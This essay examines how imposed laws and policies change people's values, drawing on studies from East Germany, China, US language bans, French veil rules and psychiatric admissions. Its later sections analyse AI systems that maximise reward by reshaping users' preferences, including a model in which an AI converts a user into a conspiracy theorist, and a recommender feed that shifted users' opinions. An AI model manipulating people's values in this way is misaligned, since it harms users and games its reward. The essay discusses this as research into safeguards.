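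Suppose most of the forty say they can live with the ban because the town listened to them first. If the council considered their objections and could have changed its mind, the listening does support its claim to decide. But they might give the same answers if the council had already signed the order and held the hearing for show. Someone would have to look at the council's records as well as the survey to tell which happened.

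## What happened after laws, schools and hospitals imposed values

Laboratory experiments can show people's short-term reactions to a fine or a message, but researchers have to study real laws, schools and hospitals to learn whether people adopt a value after living under it for years. Because they can't observe how the same people would have turned out without the imposed value, they compare them with people who weren't subject to it, such as pupils in the next state or pupils who left school just before a law took effect. These groups weren't randomly assigned, so they may have differed from the start.

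### Values that took hold

From 1945 to 1990, East Germans lived under a Communist regime that intervened heavily in the economy and redistributed a great deal of income. Then they joined West Germans under one democratic government. *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) used this history to examine whether a regime changes what people want. After reunification, East Germans wanted a larger role for the state than West Germans did, and their economic incentives did not fully explain the difference. The gap was widest among older people, who had lived under Communism longest. It was narrowing, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated in 2005 that it would take one to two generations to close.

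*Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2023) still found a gap between East and West Germans in support for a strong state 27 years after reunification, and the convergence had slowed. Even young East Germans were more favourable to a strong state, which the paper attributes to parents passing on their views. Elster suggested that a preference someone formed merely by adapting to the loss of an option is likely to reverse when the option returns. East Germans got other options back in 1990, along with free elections and a free press, and many of them kept their preference for a strong state.

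It is less certain that the regime created the gap between East and West Germans in support for state control. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, show that the two populations already differed in many ways before the Second World War, and that the war and the occupying armies affected them differently. About a fifth of the East's population also fled to the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. If people who disliked state control were more likely to leave, those who stayed would have been more in favour of it even if Communism had changed nobody's mind. This could also explain part of the wider gap among older people, since only they had had the chance to leave.

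If the regime did change people's minds, it might have done so in several ways. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* quotes two suggestions from Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, that schools taught the virtues of Communism or that people got used to an intrusive public sector. Some East Germans may also have found that they liked having a secure job. The economists Christine Laudenbach, Ulrike Malmendier and Alexandra Niessen-Ruenzi studied how Communism affected the way East Germans invest. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Communism still matters liberty still matters* (2020), the effects reversed among people who had suffered from pollution, religious oppression or even a lack of Western television. This suggests that people's experience of the regime mattered as well as its slogans.

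Between 2004 and 2010, China's government introduced new school textbooks, province by province, with the explicit aim of shaping young people's ideology. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) found in *Curriculum and ideology* that the books often changed attitudes as the government intended. For example, students who had used them thought better of how China was governed. Evidence that they also behaved differently was mixed.

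The comparison isolates the effect of the new textbooks fairly well. Cantoni and colleagues surveyed 2,000 students at Peking University and compared those who had just missed the new books with slightly younger students from the same province. Provinces switched in different years, so comparing them helped account for whatever else was changing in China. But the university entrance examinations changed along with the textbooks, and students at one of the country's top universities are among those who had learned the approved answers best. Some may have come to believe those answers, but others may only have remembered them for the survey.

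Stockholm's congestion charge resembles the trial year that changed Tom's mind about sobriety. For seven months in 2006, drivers had to pay to enter or leave the centre of the city. Polls beforehand had found most residents opposed. During the trial, traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. The charge lapsed at the end of July, and in September a narrow majority of the city's voters chose to bring it back. Support kept growing after the charge became permanent in 2007. Most of the surrounding towns that held their own votes opposed it, perhaps because their residents would pay to drive in and benefit less from the quieter streets. The trial had no control city, and the charge was never meant to protect drivers from themselves. Even so, Stockholm's residents voted after living both with and without the charge, which most people under an imposed rule never get to do.

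Approval can also rise within days of a restriction taking effect, before people could have learned much about its merits. In field studies published in 2018, Kristin Laurin, who led the experiments on speed limits, questioned people in the days just before and just after a restriction began. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably once it was in force. After Ontario banned smoking in certain public places, smokers played down how much they had smoked there before.

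### Bans that strengthened what they forbade

Sometimes imposing a value causes backlash, meaning that it drives people away from that value. The best-documented case began when the United States entered the First World War in 1917 and many Americans turned on their German neighbours. A mob in Illinois hanged one of them, Robert Prager. Before the war, public schools in cities like Cincinnati had taught children partly in German, and German-Americans ran a large network of church schools. Twenty-three states banned foreign languages from elementary classes between 1917 and 1923, either as a medium of instruction or as a subject. Ohio and Indiana named German in their bans. These laws covered private and church schools as well as public ones, until the Supreme Court struck down the restrictions on private schools in 1923.

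Fouka (2020), in *Backlash*, asked whether the bans made German-American children more American. In Ohio and Indiana, she compared those young enough to be at school under the bans with those who had already left. She then checked whether the same age groups differed as much in neighbouring Michigan and Kentucky, which had no language laws. She followed people through later censuses and army records to see whom they married, what they named their children and whether they volunteered to fight in the Second World War.

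The bans seem to have done the opposite of what lawmakers intended. In the working-paper version, Fouka (2016) estimated that affected children of German immigrants were 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to marry within their ethnic group and 7 to 9 points less likely to volunteer. They also gave their own children names that sounded more German, a change about as large as going from Ted to Adelbert.

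This happened mainly to children with two German parents. The effect was weaker or reversed for children with only one, and Fouka found no clear effect on assimilation when she averaged over everyone. The bans pushed some German-Americans away from the majority and may have drawn others closer to it. Other economists studied English-only school laws across all immigrant groups. SIOE, a society of institutional economists, reports that they found very little effect on whether children learned English, stayed in school or served in the war, as most were assimilating quickly anyway.

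Fouka (2023) attributes the backlash to parents who cared about raising their children as German and did more at home and at church when schools stopped doing it. As direct evidence, Fouka cites figures on Sunday-school pupils and on church services in German. The backlash was also stronger in counties with few Germans, where parents couldn't count on playmates to pass on the culture, and in counties with more Lutherans, whose church put great weight on schooling in German. Poor schooling is an unlikely explanation, since affected children stayed in school at least as long as others.

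States that banned German may also have treated Germans worse in other ways, so children could have been reacting more to threats and insults than to lessons in English. Fouka answers that the campaigns were equally intense in most Midwestern states, and that whether they led to a ban often depended on who happened to be in charge of education. This weakens the objection, but the main comparison still involves only four states. Refusing to volunteer is also an ambiguous sign, because a man might have loved the United States but not wanted to fight his relatives.

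Another study of the same period, Fouka's *How Do Immigrants Respond to Discrimination*, seems to show the opposite. During the war, German immigrants gave themselves and their children more American names and filed more petitions for citizenship, especially in states where anti-German feeling was strong. The two results are compatible, because a father who named his son Frank in 1918 had reason to be afraid, but by the 1930s a mother was freer to name hers Adelbert. Anyone who measured assimilation by names during the war would have thought the pressure was working.

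#### Whether France's veil bans backfired

In 2004 France banned conspicuous religious symbols in state schools, a rule aimed chiefly at Muslim girls' headscarves. In *Political Secularism and Muslim Integration in the West*, Abdelgadir and Fouka compared Muslim women who were at school when the law arrived with slightly older Muslim women, using non-Muslim women of the same ages to account for general trends. The gap in secondary schooling between Muslim and non-Muslim women more than doubled, and the employment gap grew by more than a third. Affected women reported more racism at school, but not in shops, on public transport or from the police.

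They were also more likely to identify as French and more attached to their religion. A woman who has just been told that she can't be both French and religious may well respond by insisting that she is both, which a government that sees the two identities as rivals would not expect.

A later study casts doubt on the finding about schooling. *Behind the Veil* (Maurin and Navarrete Hernandez, 2023) repeated the comparison with surveys that ran until 2019 instead of 2012, which doubled the sample, and found no significant change. It also points out that the ban began before the 2004 law. The education minister had already told head teachers in a 1994 circular to forbid "ostentatious" religious signs, so women who were 19 in 2004 had spent most of their schooldays under a similar rule.

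They found improvement when they studied the circular instead. The gaps below are the differences, in percentage points, between the shares of non-Muslims and Muslims who finished high school.

| | Born 1971–1974, too old for the ban | Born 1987–1990, at school under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 13.4 | 6.8 |
| Men | 12.5 | 10.5 |

The gap for women halved, while the change for men was small enough to be due to chance. Muslim women who had spent more of their middle-school years under the circular did better and were more likely to marry non-Muslims. The surveys didn't ask about religion, so Maurin and Navarrete Hernandez used the father's nationality at birth instead. A separate survey indicates that about 82 per cent of the women they counted as Muslim had a Muslim father. Maurin and Navarrete Hernandez know of no other policy that could have helped these girls but not their brothers,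 though other things could have changed for young women over the sixteen years.

Very few girls wore a veil to school in the early 1990s, so most of the girls who benefited probably never had one to take off. Maurin and Navarrete Hernandez think that many were under pressure from family or neighbours to wear it, and that the ban gave them an excuse. They describe a pupil's satisfaction with this formula:

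*U*(*e*, *v*) = *u*(*e*) − ½*c*(*v* − *v*<sub>max</sub>)² + *σev*

Here *e* is her effort at school, *v* is how strictly she follows her parents' religious rules there, and *v*<sub>max</sub> is the strictest observance the school allows. *c* measures how heavily her parents penalize her for falling short of that maximum. A ban lowers *v*<sub>max</sub>, so she can dress like her classmates without disobeying anyone. Its effect on her effort depends on the sign of *σ*. If observance makes school harder for her, for instance because other pupils avoid her, *σ* is negative and the ban leads her to work more. If observance makes school easier to bear, *σ* is positive and she works less.

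An average improvement therefore shows only that some girls' gains outweighed other girls' losses. For a girl who wanted to go bareheaded but couldn't say so at home, the ban worked like Gerald Dworkin's example of the forty-hour week, which enforces what workers already want but can't get alone. It didn't do this for a girl who wore the veil out of conviction, and 139 pupils were expelled in the year after the circular. We also can't tell from a high-school diploma what its holder thinks of secularism. Even the rise in mixed marriages may reflect whom these women met rather than a change in their beliefs.

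The minister appointed two mediators to help schools apply the 1994 circular, and one of them, Hanina Chérifi, later wrote that the general idea was to "convince rather than coerce". About 3,000 families asked for an explanation, and more than 95 per cent of them then complied. These families also faced the threat of expulsion, since a girl who kept her veil on could be expelled under the circular, as under the 2004 law. There was much less veiling left to stop by 2004, when expulsions fell to 47, so comparing the two years doesn't show that persuasion worked better than the law.

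### Marriage laws that came from nearer or further away

Same-sex marriage in the United States looks like a test of whether it matters who imposes a value. It was already legal in some states when the Supreme Court made it legal nationwide in June 2015. In *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias*, Ofosu, Chambers and colleagues (2019) used measures of bias completed by about a million people, and worked out which state each person lived in. Some measures were direct questions about people's feelings. Others were timed tests of how quickly people linked gay people with good or bad words, which make it harder to give an answer for show.

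Anti-gay bias was already falling before any state legalised same-sex marriage. In states that legalised it themselves, bias then fell about twice as fast, according to Courthouse News. In the 15 states that had not legalised it before the federal ruling, bias rose immediately afterwards. A simple reading is that people accept a new norm when their own state adopts it but resent it when the federal government imposes it.

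But the states that held out until 2015 were also generally more hostile to same-sex marriage to begin with. Eric Hehman, one of the researchers, suggests in an account by McGill University (2019) that support there was still too low for a majority to accept the ruling. He also acknowledges that laws and attitudes may influence each other. A state where attitudes are changing fast is more likely to change its law, and its attitudes might have kept changing fast without a new law.

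The label "local" is also too broad. In Utah and Oklahoma, federal judges overturned bans that voters had approved, and same-sex couples were marrying in both states by the end of 2014. If only 15 states count as having had the change forced on them in 2015, the study must count states like these as local, though their residents didn't choose the new law any more than Texans did. The study therefore compares earlier with later legalisation at least as much as it compares local with outside decisions.

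European evidence suggests that laws can change attitudes, but it doesn't show whether the source of the law matters. Cevat Giray Aksoy and colleagues used surveys from 2002 to 2016 to compare European countries that recognised same-sex relationships at different times. Attitudes to gay people improved only after recognition, and views on other social issues didn't change in the same way. This makes it less likely that the laws merely followed opinion. But people may have become more tolerant of gay neighbours without coming to see marriage between men as a good thing. They may also have given survey answers that had become respectable rather than their own views.

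### What might separate adoption from backlash

These cases differ in too many ways to test any single explanation properly, but comparing them does rule out some explanations.

| Case | Did the people affected help to decide? | Did it single out a minority's way of life? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| East German socialism | No | Not mainly | Lasting support for a large state |
| Chinese textbooks | No | No | Attitudes often shifted |
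| Stockholm's charge | Yes, after a trial | No | Support grew |
| German-language bans | Only as a minority | Yes | Backlash where both parents were German |
| French veil rules | Only as a minority | Yes | Disputed effects on schooling, stronger religious identity |
| Marriage by federal ruling | No | Not directly | Bias rose at first |

East Germans and Chinese schoolchildren adopted values they had no say in choosing, so people can adopt a value without taking part in the decision. Dictatorships may even have an advantage in instilling values, since they can keep rival teachers away from children. That control is a reason to doubt what people say under a dictatorship, but many East Germans still wanted a large state after 1990, when they could speak freely.

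A threat to identity fits the cases better. German parents mostly wanted their children to learn English, but Ohio also took away something that marked those children as German, at a time when people were attacking Germans in the street. Differences between families support this explanation more strongly than differences between cases, because children under the same law reacted differently depending on how German their homes were.

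But a threat to identity isn't always enough to cause backlash. Some of the school language policies Fouka lists, such as those of nineteenth-century France, did make people more alike. Perhaps backlash also requires that a group have the means to keep its language alive. German-Americans had churches, Sunday schools and parents who knew the language well enough to teach it. A minority with none of these might resent a ban just as much and still lose its language within two generations. If so, a group that shows no backlash may have been too weak to resist a policy it never agreed with.

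Visible benefits probably help as well. Stockholm's drivers could see that the roads were emptier, while East Germans with bad memories of the regime didn't adopt its outlook. The families targeted by the ban on German gained very little from it, because their children were already learning English.

The chance of repeal doesn't predict as reliably whether people will accept a rule. Laurin and colleagues' experiments suggest that people rationalise a restriction they consider final and resist one that might be reversed. Yet Stockholm's congestion charge became popular even though it began as a trial, and the backlash among German-Americans appeared in marriages and enlistments long after the Supreme Court had struck down the bans on private schools. People's reactions to an uncertain rule in a laboratory may be too short-lived to matter over such long periods.

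### What involuntary patients said afterwards

None of these researchers asked people whether it had been right to overrule them, but psychiatrists have asked their patients. Laws on involuntary admission are based on the assumption that acute illness can stop people from seeing that they need a hospital. If so, most patients should approve of their admission once they have recovered. Such impaired judgment is close to the condition Rawls set for paternalism, and it makes the patients' later approval more relevant than that of his two converts, who had been of sound mind.

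Between July 2003 and October 2005, researchers in eleven European countries interviewed 2,326 people within a week of their involuntary admission. They went back after one month and after three, and asked, "Today, do you find it right or wrong that you were admitted to hospital?" Patients answered on a scale from 0 to 10. After a month 55 per cent gave a score above the midpoint, and after three months 63 per cent did. (About a tenth chose the midpoint itself, and the researchers counted them with those who thought it wrong.)

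The answers varied a great deal from place to place. The table gives some of the sites.

| Site | Eligible patients interviewed at the start | "Right" after one month | "Right" after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naples, Italy | 46% | 71% | 86% |
| Dresden, Germany | 31% | 64% | 70% |
| Michalovce, Slovakia | 67% | 67% | 69% |
| East London, England | 59% | 47% | 54% |
| Vilnius, Lithuania | 71% | 39% | 51% |
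| Örebro, Sweden | 32% | 58% | 46% |

Some of these differences may be noise, since only 45 patients in Vilnius and 54 in Örebro answered the question at three months. But age, sex, diagnosis and symptoms didn't explain the variation. The researchers wondered whether legal safeguards, such as a court's approval or guaranteed legal help, did. Germany had all seven of the safeguards they looked for and England had only one, which fits that explanation, but Sweden's five and Italy's three don't. They called this explanation speculative, and also mentioned survey-answering habits and how staff treat patients as possible explanations.

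Men were more likely than women to think their admission was right, as were people who lived with others, while patients with schizophrenia were less likely to think so. After the researchers adjusted for these factors, how ill someone had been on arrival made no clear difference, which counts against the view that continuing illness explains most of the disapproval.

The missing patients matter even more. Hospitals had admitted 4,651 eligible people, but 728 left before an interviewer reached them, 771 were too unwell and 826 refused. By three months only 1,497, about a third of those eligible, said whether their admission had been right. Those who said it was right were about 20 per cent of everyone eligible, which would be the true figure if all the missing patients thought their admission was wrong. If they all thought it was right, the figure would be 88 per cent. Neither extreme is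 likely, and in England the patients whom researchers missed resembled the others in age, sex and diagnosis. But patients who are alike in these ways can differ in how angry they are, and someone furious about being locked up has a good reason to refuse an interview about it. The rise from 55 to 63 per cent may also come partly from unhappy patients dropping out.

The kind of force staff used may have affected whether patients later thought their admission was justified. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, which covers ten European countries and appears to include many of the same patients, found that 58 per cent of those given forced medication later thought so, compared with 65 per cent of the rest. Seclusion and physical restraint made no clear difference. Patients who resisted treatment most were presumably more likely to be given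 forced medication, so the medication itself may not have caused the lower figure.

About 11 per cent of those interviewed at three months in the ten-country study were still in hospital, where it can be in a patient's interest to sound reasonable. Even patients who sincerely call their admission "right" can mean different things. A patient may now share the doctors' reasons for bringing him in. He may think they did their best and still hate what they did, or he may have stopped arguing because the matter is over. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, a study of two South African hospitals, shows how much the wording matters. At discharge, two thirds of patients recognised that they had needed to be there, but only a little over a third were pleased that they had been admitted.

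Neither answer quite measures endorsement. Someone can be pleased because he got a rest, or recognise a need without wanting anyone to act on it again. The surveys of East Germans and of Chinese students can't distinguish endorsement from resignation either.

Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025), in *Involuntary hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, asked nine Danish patients with schizophrenia a more searching question: what would they do if they met somebody in the state described in their own medical chart? A patient who would take that stranger to hospital accepts the reason for what the doctors did to him, while one who has merely made peace with his own admission might leave the stranger alone. Nine interviews are far too few to estimate how common either attitude is, but researchers could ask thousands of patients the same question. They could also ask a man who has come to like his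 dry town whether he would vote to close the bar in the next town.

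## How to design and judge systems that change what people want

Psychiatrists learn what patients think of an involuntary admission only afterward. Anyone who designs a policy, a school or an app that will change what people want has to decide beforehand whether the change is acceptable, and may be tempted to decide by predicting that people will be glad of it.

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote that the aim of nudging should be to make people better off "as judged by themselves". A nudge is a way of presenting options that steers people but leaves them free to choose something else, such as enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. They accepted that nudging is paternalistic, but this test was supposed to stop planners from imposing their own idea of a good life.

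It works well when people already have the goal. Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, describes Luke, who has heart disease and forgets his pills until his doctor starts texting him reminders. Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and manages it after the government puts disturbing pictures on cigarette packets. Both men wanted the result before anyone nudged them. The economist Robert Sugden doubted that many people would admit to a problem of self-control like Ted's, so Sunstein asked about 200 people online, and 70 per cent said they had one. (His question began by telling them that many people do, which may have made it easier to agree.)

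The test fails when the nudge changes the preferences of the person judging it. Sunstein imagines that Mary is automatically enrolled in a cheap health plan with limited cover, likes it and doesn't want to switch. In a parallel world, she starts in an expensive plan with generous cover and likes that one just as much. Whichever plan she gets, she will judge herself better off with it. This is a much milder form of the problem of Rawls's two converts.

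Sunstein concedes that in such cases the test can rule out some options but can't determine which of the rest is best. When an employer moves the salads to the front of the cafeteria, Gretchen starts eating them and likes them. If she had hated them, the new layout would have failed the test. To choose among the options that pass, Sunstein suggests measuring people's welfare directly, or finding out what well-informed people choose when nobody sets a default for them. The second method is sensible for health plans, since most people want roughly the same things from insurance. It is less useful for sobriety, because well-informed people disagree about evenings at the bar, and they formed their opinions in towns that already had or lacked bars.

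Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same gap in decisions that transform a person's life, such as becoming a parent. People may be happy with their choice either way, so asking them afterwards can't show which choice was better. Measures of welfare might settle it, but Paul and Sunstein acknowledge serious doubts about whether one scale can measure both lives.

### Weighing present values against later ones

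Suppose a man rates evenings at the bar at 10 and sober evenings at 4. A system, such as a ban or an app, gives him sober evenings and also changes his values, so that he now rates evenings at the bar at 2 and sober evenings at 12.

| | Left alone, with evenings at the bar | Shaped, with sober evenings |
|---|---|---|
| By his present values | 10 | 4 |
| By the values he would have after shaping | 2 | 12 |

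His present values favour leaving him alone, by 10 to 4, and the new ones favour shaping him, by 12 to 2, so each set supports the life that goes with it.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. He treats a person facing such a choice as deciding for a group made up of her past, present and future selves. Future selves get some weight because the decision affects them. Past selves may deserve some too, because their sacrifices put her where she is. In a later article, "Nudging for Changing Selves", he used this account to seek a replacement for Thaler and Sunstein's test.

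In the example, let *w* be the weight of the man's later values and 1 − *w* the weight of his present ones. If the system leaves him alone, his values never change, so he rates his evenings at 10 both now and later, and the weighted average is 10. If the system shapes him, the average is 4(1 − *w*) + 12*w*, or 4 + 8*w*. This is more than 10 only if *w* is more than 3/4.

That calculation ignores the shaped man's low opinion of the bar, because nobody will hold that opinion if the system leaves him alone. Counting it would lower the score for leaving him alone to 10 − 8*w*, and shaping would score higher once *w* passed three eighths. Leaving it out seems right, because otherwise a system could strengthen the case for shaping people just by making them despise whatever it took away.

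Averaging makes shaping harder to justify, but a system can still strengthen its case by making people love what they get. If it raised the man's rating of sobriety to 30 instead of 12, shaping would win once his later values had a weight of only about 23 per cent. Averaging also assumes that his ratings before and after the change are on the same scale, which is hard to check.

A further difficulty arises when someone else makes the choice. A woman deciding whether to have children can decide for herself how much her future self should count, but a council that sets *w* for the man at the bar is deciding for him how much his present opinion matters, which is roughly what he was objecting to.

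### Machines that gain by changing people

An AI system can change people's values without anyone intending it to. Many systems learn by reinforcement, adjusting their behaviour to earn a higher score, called a reward. Designers often base the reward on what people seem to prefer and treat those preferences as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows what can happen when those preferences change.

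In their model, each step has a situation *s*, an action *a* by the AI, and a state of mind *θ*, which covers the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. The action can change both the situation and the state of mind. Each state of mind has its own way of scoring what happened, *R*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′), where *s*′ is the situation that follows. A designer who wants the AI to maximise the total score has to choose which *θ* to use for scoring each step, and the mathematics doesn't determine that choice.

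Their main example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see any, and scores the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores every later one at +100. If the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. Any system that plans at least three steps ahead therefore gets the highest total by converting him.

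Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person with two possible states of mind who can't go back to the first. Suppose the AI can get a higher long-run average score by changing him than by any policy that leaves him as he is. Then a system that counts momentary satisfaction will change him if it plans far enough ahead, because the loss from the change happens once and the gain continues. Making the system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help. A system that plans only one step ahead may serve clickbait, which people click on now and resent later, whereas one that plans further ahead would account for that resentment.

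They compare eight standards for scoring the AI's behaviour, and each has a serious fault:

| Standard | Whose values do the scoring | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | It pays to make people easier to satisfy |
| Final | The person's at the end | Only the last opinion counts, so any manipulation that secures it pays |
| Initial | The person's at the start | The system can lock in old values or make the later person miserable |
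| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | It gives up on improving on that path, and bad influence is still possible |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic | The person's at the present step only | The AI is less capable and may still influence people |
| Privileged | One set of values that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can move the person away from it |
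| Unambiguous improvement | Every set of values the person could come to have | Often only inaction satisfies all of them |

The fault in using initial values is the least obvious, since a system that ignores later values seems to have no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this fault with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. He hates living as a poet, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have wanted it to.

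The last standard in the table is Carroll and colleagues' proposal. It allows the AI to act only if every possible version of the person would prefer the result to having no AI, and then requires a policy that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This protects whatever would have happened without the AI, good or bad. It would block the system that makes the man at the bar sober, since his present self rates the result at 4 instead of 10, but it would also block a system that taught a sober man to love the bar.

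These examples prove that each standard can fail, but not that it usually does. They also assume that the designer knows exactly what the person wants in each state of mind, so real systems face a harder problem. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose values are changing. Their model has no direct way to express a wish about being influenced. A drinker who asks an app to help him stop caring about drink is in a very different position from Bob, and that difference matters more than any of the scores.

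#### What X's feed did to its users

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come close to the real-time standard, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and Zhuravskaya measured what one such system did to people's opinions. In 2023 they randomly assigned active American users of X to either an algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks.

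Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their views became more conservative on some subjects, including which policies matter most and the war in Ukraine. Their party identification didn't detectably change. Users who switched the other way showed no comparable change. The researchers attribute this difference partly to the algorithm leading users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off.

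This evidence covers one platform in one year, and people who had already chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users. It also doesn't show that anybody at X set out to change opinions. But the system did change views, and turning it off didn't undo the change. By Elster's test, the new opinions would look learned, because they survived the return of the old option. But they may have survived only because people were still hearing from a new set of voices the algorithm had introduced.

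### Limits on how far and how fast

If systems are going to change people anyway, designers might limit the amount of change. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose letting an AI promote a person's well-being only within several constraints. One, which they call bounded influence, limits how much and how quickly the AI may change his preferences. The AI also shouldn't set his short-term wants against his deeper values, leave him with more false beliefs, or produce a life that he will reject at the end. When it is unsure what he wants, it should keep his options open.

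They compare the person's expected preferences at time *t* under the AI's policy, *π*, with what they would be under some baseline policy, *π*<sub>0</sub>:

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E<sub>*π*</sub>[*θ*<sub>*t*</sub>], E<sub>*π*0</sub>[*θ*<sub>*t*</sub>])

Here *d* is the distance between the two. The sum of these distances over the whole period must not exceed a budget *B*, and no single distance may exceed a cap, *δ*<sub>max</sub>.

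Suppose the man would go on rating sobriety at 4 without the AI, and that the budget is 6 and the cap 3. Over three months, an AI could bring him to 7 in different ways:

| His rating in each month | Gaps | Total | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3 | 6 | Yes |
| 7, 7, 7 | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | No |
| 4, 4, 7 | 0, 0, 3 | 3 | Yes |

The budget stops the AI from converting him at once and keeping him that way, but it allows a sudden conversion in the last month, which uses less of the budget than the gradual one. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the distance from the baseline at any moment. A speed limit would compare each month's distance with the previous month's.

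The formula also compares averages, so an AI that was equally likely to make the man love sobriety or detest it could leave his expected rating at 4 and use none of the budget, even though either outcome would change him a great deal. Measuring the gap for each possible outcome and then averaging the gaps would fix this. Both faults look repairable, and Kanwal and Tran call their model a sketch.

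A deeper problem is choosing the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran say depends on the setting. For a chatbot it might be minimal intervention, but an AI tutor should perhaps be compared with a human teacher, who is supposed to change what pupils care about. They admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing preferences reflect addiction, violence or discrimination. In the town, one resident could take life with open bars and beer advertisements as the baseline and find that the ban has a large influence on people's values, while another could start from a town where nobody had ever sold alcohol and find that the bars do. Bounding influence therefore still requires judging which values are healthy, although the bound seemed to make that judgement unnecessary.

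People's answers also change when nobody is trying to influence them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked about 400 people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the cases over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer to the same case between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the case was hard. Some seemed to be simplifying how they decided, while others seemed merely inconsistent. A cap on an AI's influence has to allow for this, or changes that would have happened anyway will be attributed to the AI. But a generous allowance lets a system push people a little at a time without exceeding the cap.

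### Values for a machine that everyone shares

A popular AI system resembles the dry town in one respect. Its developer chooses the values it acts on, and a great many people who had no part in the choice have to deal with the result.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made an ambitious proposal for choosing these values in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He wanted to keep the programmers of an AI powerful enough to remake the world from imposing their own values on everyone else. He proposed that the AI should instead work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI should act where these wishes agree, and should need less agreement to refrain from an action than to take it.

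In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B serves what he wants, and he would see this once someone told him. Yudkowsky used "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a result to people as they are now, and he saw that large distances were a reason for caution. This resembles Rosati's requirement that a person be able to see why an improved self's verdict matters.

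As the distance grows, the proposal becomes Bosanquet's "real will" worked out by computer, and like the law-writing algorithm that Lovett and Zuehl imagine, it gives people rules they had no hand in making. The extrapolation may also have no single result. A man who read the medical evidence before meeting his sober neighbours might end up with different wishes than if he had met them first. Carroll and colleagues class extrapolated volition as a privileged standard, so somebody has to decide which improvements count. Yudkowsky hoped the extrapolation could help decide this, but a programmer would still have to choose its starting point.

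#### Asking the public

AI companies have tried the simpler method of asking people. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a written list of principles, and Anthropic trained a model on it. The public's list overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. This model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's principles and showed less social bias on a standard test. Anthropic later added a principle about disability rights from this exercise to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

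In 2023, OpenAI paid for ten outside experiments in democratic decision-making. In 2025, it asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible chatbot replies, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI revised parts of it where they didn't. It declined to adopt their views on political content tailored to particular audiences because it feared mass persuasion.

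That refusal may well have been wise, but it shows that these were consultations. The company chose the participants and the questions, then decided which answers to adopt. Selecting statements with broad support also leaves the company to settle divisive questions itself, and those are the questions on which someone is most likely to live under a value she rejects.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask what such exercises could justify even if companies ran them well. Many people favour democratic input because they fear that an AI aligned by experts would coerce its users. Steingrüber and Baum say that this argument needs four claims:

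- An AI's values can really coerce the people who use it.
- That coercion would be unjustified if experts alone chose the values.
- A democratic procedure can justify it.
- Experts have no other way to prevent or justify it.

They find problems with each. Suppose an AI shopping assistant refuses to order meat. If its user can easily buy meat herself or switch to another assistant, it coerces her no more than a vegan supermarket does. It would coerce her if everyone had to shop through it. Experts could therefore prevent the coercion without a vote, by making sure people can choose among AIs with different values.

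A democratic procedure also needs rules, such as equal votes or respectful debate, and some people will reject those rules. A procedure that accepts only what everybody can agree on may produce principles too thin to govern an AI, and whoever fills in the rest will be imposing values again. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts alone or the public alone may not be enough, and suggest combining them and preventing monopolies.

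Their point about choice is convincing as far as coercion goes. But an assistant can leave its user free to switch and still change her so that she no longer wants to. If it has praised vegetarian food to her for two years, her freedom to switch may not mean much. Someone who worries more about influence than force will need other protections as well.

#### One set of values for each user

The town has to vote because its bar is either open or shut for everyone, but software can behave differently for each person. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, imagines that 60 per cent of the people who rate a chatbot's answers prefer them direct and 40 per cent prefer careful qualifications. A model trained on the combined ratings will be direct with everybody, but one that learns each user's taste can satisfy both groups.

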